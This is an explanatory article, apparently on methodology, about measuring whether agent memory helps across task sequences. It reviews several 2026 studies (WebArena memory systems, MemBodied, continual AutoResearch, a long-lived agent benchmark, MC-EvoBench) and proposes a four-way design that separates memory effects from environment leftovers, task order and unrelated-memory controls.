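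The researchers also ran the stateless agent on Gemini with 10 steps and full pages. Its average, weighted by the number of tasks on each website, was 41.4%, barely above ASI's 41.0%. Most of its lead over ASI therefore came from the extra steps and shorter pages. Even so, the memory systems showed no advantage at an equal number of steps.

Memory may have little opportunity to help on WebArena. Its tasks are largely self-contained, so an agent seldom needs a fact from an earlier one. The researchers acknowledge that memory could help more on tasks where more information carries over.

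A stateless agent, which keeps no memory between tasks, can still affect later tasks because its changes to a shared WebArena site remain.

### Why rerunning one failed task isn't enough

Suppose the agent fails task 30 of the 187 shopping tasks because a website stops responding. If the agent is stateless and the website is clean, the evaluator can rerun task 30 and replace the result. If the agent has a memory system, tasks 31 to 187 have already run without whatever it would have learned from succeeding, and rerunning only task 30 doesn't change those 157 scores.

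ReasoningBank might have an additional problem because it learns from failures. If it attributed the failure to the agent's search method instead of the server, it could save bad advice that affects every later task that retrieves it.

The researchers conclude that a proper repair means rerunning the whole experiment. In their own runs, they immediately reran a task when they noticed a network failure or browser crash, so that the memory could still be updated from it. This works only if someone notices in time. An evaluator who saves the memory and the environment after every task can instead restore both to their state just before task 30 and rerun the remaining 158 tasks.

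The shopping results don't clearly show that accumulated mistakes make memory systems less repeatable. With Gemini, the share of tasks that succeeded in some but not all of three runs was 11.8% for the stateless agent and 11.2% to 15.0% for the others. With GPT-5.4-mini, the stateless agent had the largest share, at 18.7%. These figures also include ordinary rerun noise, so they don't measure how far one early failure spreads.

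### Carrying memory over can lower success

*MemBodied* (Pala, Majumder and colleagues, 2026) studies a robot-control model with a fixed-size memory for use within one episode. In one simulated task, the robot has to carry a block from one of four pads to the centre, push a button and then return the block to its starting pad. By then the camera image no longer shows which pad that was, so the model has to remember it.

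The software normally resets this memory before each attempt. In an exploratory test, the researchers carried it over to the next attempt, and mean success across five tasks fell from 50.0% to 36.8%. On the task with four pads, success fell from 40% to 18%, as one would expect if the robot sometimes recalled the pad from an earlier attempt. The researchers didn't confirm that this was the cause.

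One task improved from 22% to 28%. With 50 attempts per condition, that is a change from 11 successes to 14, which could easily be due to chance.

Pala and colleagues trained the model with a memory that started fresh each time, so their test is weak evidence about systems designed to keep what they learn. It is better evidence of what can happen when a harness fails to clear a memory. The harm might have been greater without a second store, a compact record of the opening scene, which the software reset in both conditions.

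### Research agents find good solutions sooner

In *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch*, Qin, Deng and colleagues (2026) tested five agents on short sequences of machine-learning problems. In one condition, the agent kept its conversation, files, code and results from problem to problem. In the other, it started each problem with a new session and an empty workspace. Agents usually had up to 30 minutes per problem. The problems in a sequence shared some structure but had different targets or data, so an agent couldn't just resubmit its previous solution.

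The researchers measured efficiency by averaging the agent's best score so far over the whole time limit, counting the score as zero until the first valid solution. If an agent finds a solution worth 80 points 6 minutes into a 30-minute limit and never improves on it, its efficiency is 80 × 24/30 = 64. If it finds the same solution after 15 minutes, its efficiency is 40, though its final score is still 80.

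| Agent | Efficiency gain from keeping state | Final-score gain |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | +21.3 | +0.4 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | +20.9 | +7.6 |
| Opus 5 | +7.5 | −0.9 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | +6.1 | −0.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | +3.0 | +0.2 |

Keeping state mainly helped the agents start faster. Kimi K3 reached its first valid solution 9.2 minutes sooner on average, and Sonnet 4.6 did so 8.6 minutes sooner. Averaged over the five agents, the best score was 24.0 points higher when agents kept state a quarter of the way through the time limit, but only 1.2 points higher at the end.

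Qin and colleagues also varied the time limit for GPT-5.6-Sol on one family of problems, running each comparison three times. As the limit rose from 15 to 30 to 60 minutes, persistence improved efficiency and final score by less. It improved the quality of the first solution by more, perhaps because spending longer on earlier problems gave the agent more to learn from.

The smaller gains in the table are uncertain because most comparisons used a single pair of runs. When the researchers repeated the main comparison for GPT-5.6-Sol, its efficiency gains varied by as much as 7.1 points, more than its average gain of 6.1. It is also unclear what helped, because the agent kept or lost its conversation and its files together. The gains could come from remembering a lesson or from reusing a script left in a folder.

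### A benchmark that rewards memory

Memory made a much larger difference in the benchmark from *Towards Robust Long-Lived Agents* (Huang, Guo and colleagues, 2026). The benchmark has 18 simulated applications, such as a cinema booking system and a company file store, and gives agents 16 to 32 tasks in a row in each one. Averaged over 20 models, the task score was 59.8 out of 100 when agents kept their notes, skills and history, and 18.4 when the harness cleared them after each task.

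The benchmark's design explains much of the contrast with WebArena. Huang and colleagues first chose facts and rules that an agent could discover in each application, then wrote tasks that need them repeatedly. They also limited the agent's resources so that it couldn't search for everything again in every task. How much memory helps depends heavily on how much the tasks have in common, so a gain on one benchmark is weak evidence of a gain on another.

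The benchmark also changes an application at 26 points in the sequences without telling the agent. For example, it replaces some of the cinema system's showtimes before task 9, so a lesson that was correct for the first eight tasks becomes wrong. After the first task affected by a change, the best model had recorded only 37.6% of the new information it needed.

Agents kept facts that were still true more reliably than they replaced outdated ones. Huang and colleagues followed 487 cases in which a model had recorded the relevant facts correctly before the change. By the fourth affected task, the notes contained about 65% of the replacement facts and 91% of the unchanged ones. In the file store, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B wrote down new folder identifiers but left the old ones in a saved skill, so its records conflicted.

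Success may therefore drop late in a sequence without any leakage, because the agent is following a lesson that it learned legitimately but that is no longer true.

Both conditions in this benchmark also keep the application's state from task to task. The two copies of the application start out identical but diverge as the agents act. For instance, an agent with notes may complete more bookings and leave fewer seats for its later tasks. The measured difference between the conditions includes any such effects.

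### Controlling what may persist

*MC-EvoBench* (Song, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used stricter controls for agents that play Minecraft, a game in which players gather materials and make tools. Leftover items are a problem there because the benchmark checks whether the agent has the required item before it acts. An agent still carrying a pickaxe from an earlier task could therefore pass a later pickaxe task in zero steps.

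The researchers let an agent practise on some tasks, then froze the memory it had produced. They reset the world and the agent's inventory and gave a new copy of the agent only that memory, which it could read but not change. Some agents got a memory from related practice tasks and others got one from unrelated tasks. A third group practised the related tasks in a different order, and a fourth had no earlier practice.

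Related practice didn't reliably help. When making wooden tools, agents passed 20% of the steps after related practice and 32% without any. For stone tools, the figures were 5% and 15%. But each condition had only five runs, and the 95% intervals for the differences between related practice and the two kinds of control practice all included zero.

The agents also played the game poorly, passing only 8% to 15% of the steps in the related practice tasks, so their memories may have contained little worth carrying over. The study is more useful as a model of how to control what persists between tasks than as evidence that memory doesn't help.

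### Separating memory from leftovers

These designs compare different pairs of conditions. Song and colleagues reset the environment in every condition and varied the memory. Huang and colleagues also varied the memory but let the environment persist throughout. Qin and colleagues, in their main comparison, kept both or cleared both. An evaluator who wants to separate intended from unintended carry-over needs all four combinations of memory and environment:

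1. Declare the permitted store, for example one database of notes. The declaration should also say whether the store may contain grades, and whether repeated trials of one task may share it.
2. Run the earlier episodes, then save the store and the environment separately.
3. Start the later task from each of the four combinations, using a new conversation each time and resetting everything outside the store and the environment.
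4. Repeat from the second step with new earlier episodes, because a different history may leave different notes and files.

The rule on repeated trials matters because a permitted memory store can carry a complete answer from one trial to the next. Provenance labels help an evaluator enforce the rule, since a search for copied text would miss a paraphrased solution.

In an invented example, an agent repairs a bug after several earlier episodes in the same repository, with these success rates:

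| | Environment reset | Environment kept |
|---|---|---|
| Memory cleared | 50% | 58% |
| Memory kept | 60% | 80% |

With a reset environment, memory raises success by 10 points. With no memory, the leftover files raise it by 8. If the two effects simply added up, keeping both would give 68%, but the actual rate is 80%. The extra 12 points are the interaction:

80 − 60 − 58 + 50 = 12

An interaction like this could arise if a note in memory read "the expired-session repair is on the branch login-fix." If a reset has removed the branch, the note helps only as a hint about the cause. Without the note, the agent may never look at the branch. With both the note and the branch, the agent can go straight to a working repair.

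Memory adds 10 points when the environment is cleared between tasks. An evaluator who kept the environment both with and without memory would credit memory with 22 points, and one who compared keeping everything with clearing everything would credit it with 30.

Interactions can also be negative. If the note and the branch each contained the whole repair, having both would help little more than having one. A reset can make a good memory harmful by removing the files it describes, so the agent wastes time looking for them. An evaluator who restores a realistic set of leftover files before each episode should therefore restore notes that match them.

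Measuring an interaction takes more runs than measuring the effect of memory alone. At the same error rates as before, detecting the 12-point interaction takes about 490 runs in each of four groups, while detecting the 10-point effect of memory takes about 390 in each of two. Before doing these runs, evaluators can use logs or planted markers to check whether the agent encounters any leftovers.

This version of the design measures one later task. To study how experience builds up, the evaluator can run whole sequences of tasks under each of the four conditions. The effects then become harder to separate, because resetting the environment changes what happens in the agent's episodes and therefore what notes it writes.

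### Several orders and an unrelated memory

An agent with memory should be tested on several task orders. An early success may supply a lesson that helps with every later task, but in another order the same success would come too late to help. The evaluator should run each order more than once to separate the effect of order from rerun noise, and use the same set of orders for every condition.

The first task in each sequence provides a check. The memory store is still empty, so keeping or clearing it should make no difference. A large gap on this task means that the setups differ in some other way or that the results are very noisy.

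Qin and colleagues generated three sets of artificial problems. On these sets, four of the five agents had a larger average efficiency gain on every later problem than on the first. Accumulating experience should produce this pattern, but each set had a fixed order, so the later problems may have been ones where earlier work helps more. Running the same problems in other orders would distinguish the two explanations.

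A memory can also change an agent's behavior just by adding text to its input. The evaluator can test for this by giving some agents a memory of similar length from unrelated tasks. Qin and colleagues did this with short cards on which agents had summarized their earlier experiments. Each agent started a new session with cards from related problems, cards from unrelated problems, or no cards. For Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4, related and unrelated cards raised the final score by about the same amount compared with no cards. If the study had not included unrelated cards, the gain would have seemed to come from the lessons in the related ones.

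Compared with unrelated cards, relevant cards improved the first solutions of Opus 5, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.6-Sol by 2.6 to 5.9 points but lowered the efficiency of all three. In some of Sonnet's runs, very specific cards kept it using a weaker type of forecasting model, so a relevant lesson can hurt an agent's results by discouraging it from trying other approaches.

Evaluators should compare related memory with both unrelated memory and no memory. In the wooden-tool tests by Song and colleagues, agents passed 20% of the steps with related memory, 16% with unrelated memory and 32% with none. Taken at face value, having any memory hurt the agents, and related lessons recovered only 4 points of the loss. These differences may be due to chance, since each condition had only five runs, but an evaluator who used only the unrelated-memory control would have concluded that related memory helped, while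 one who used only the no-memory control would have concluded that it hurt.
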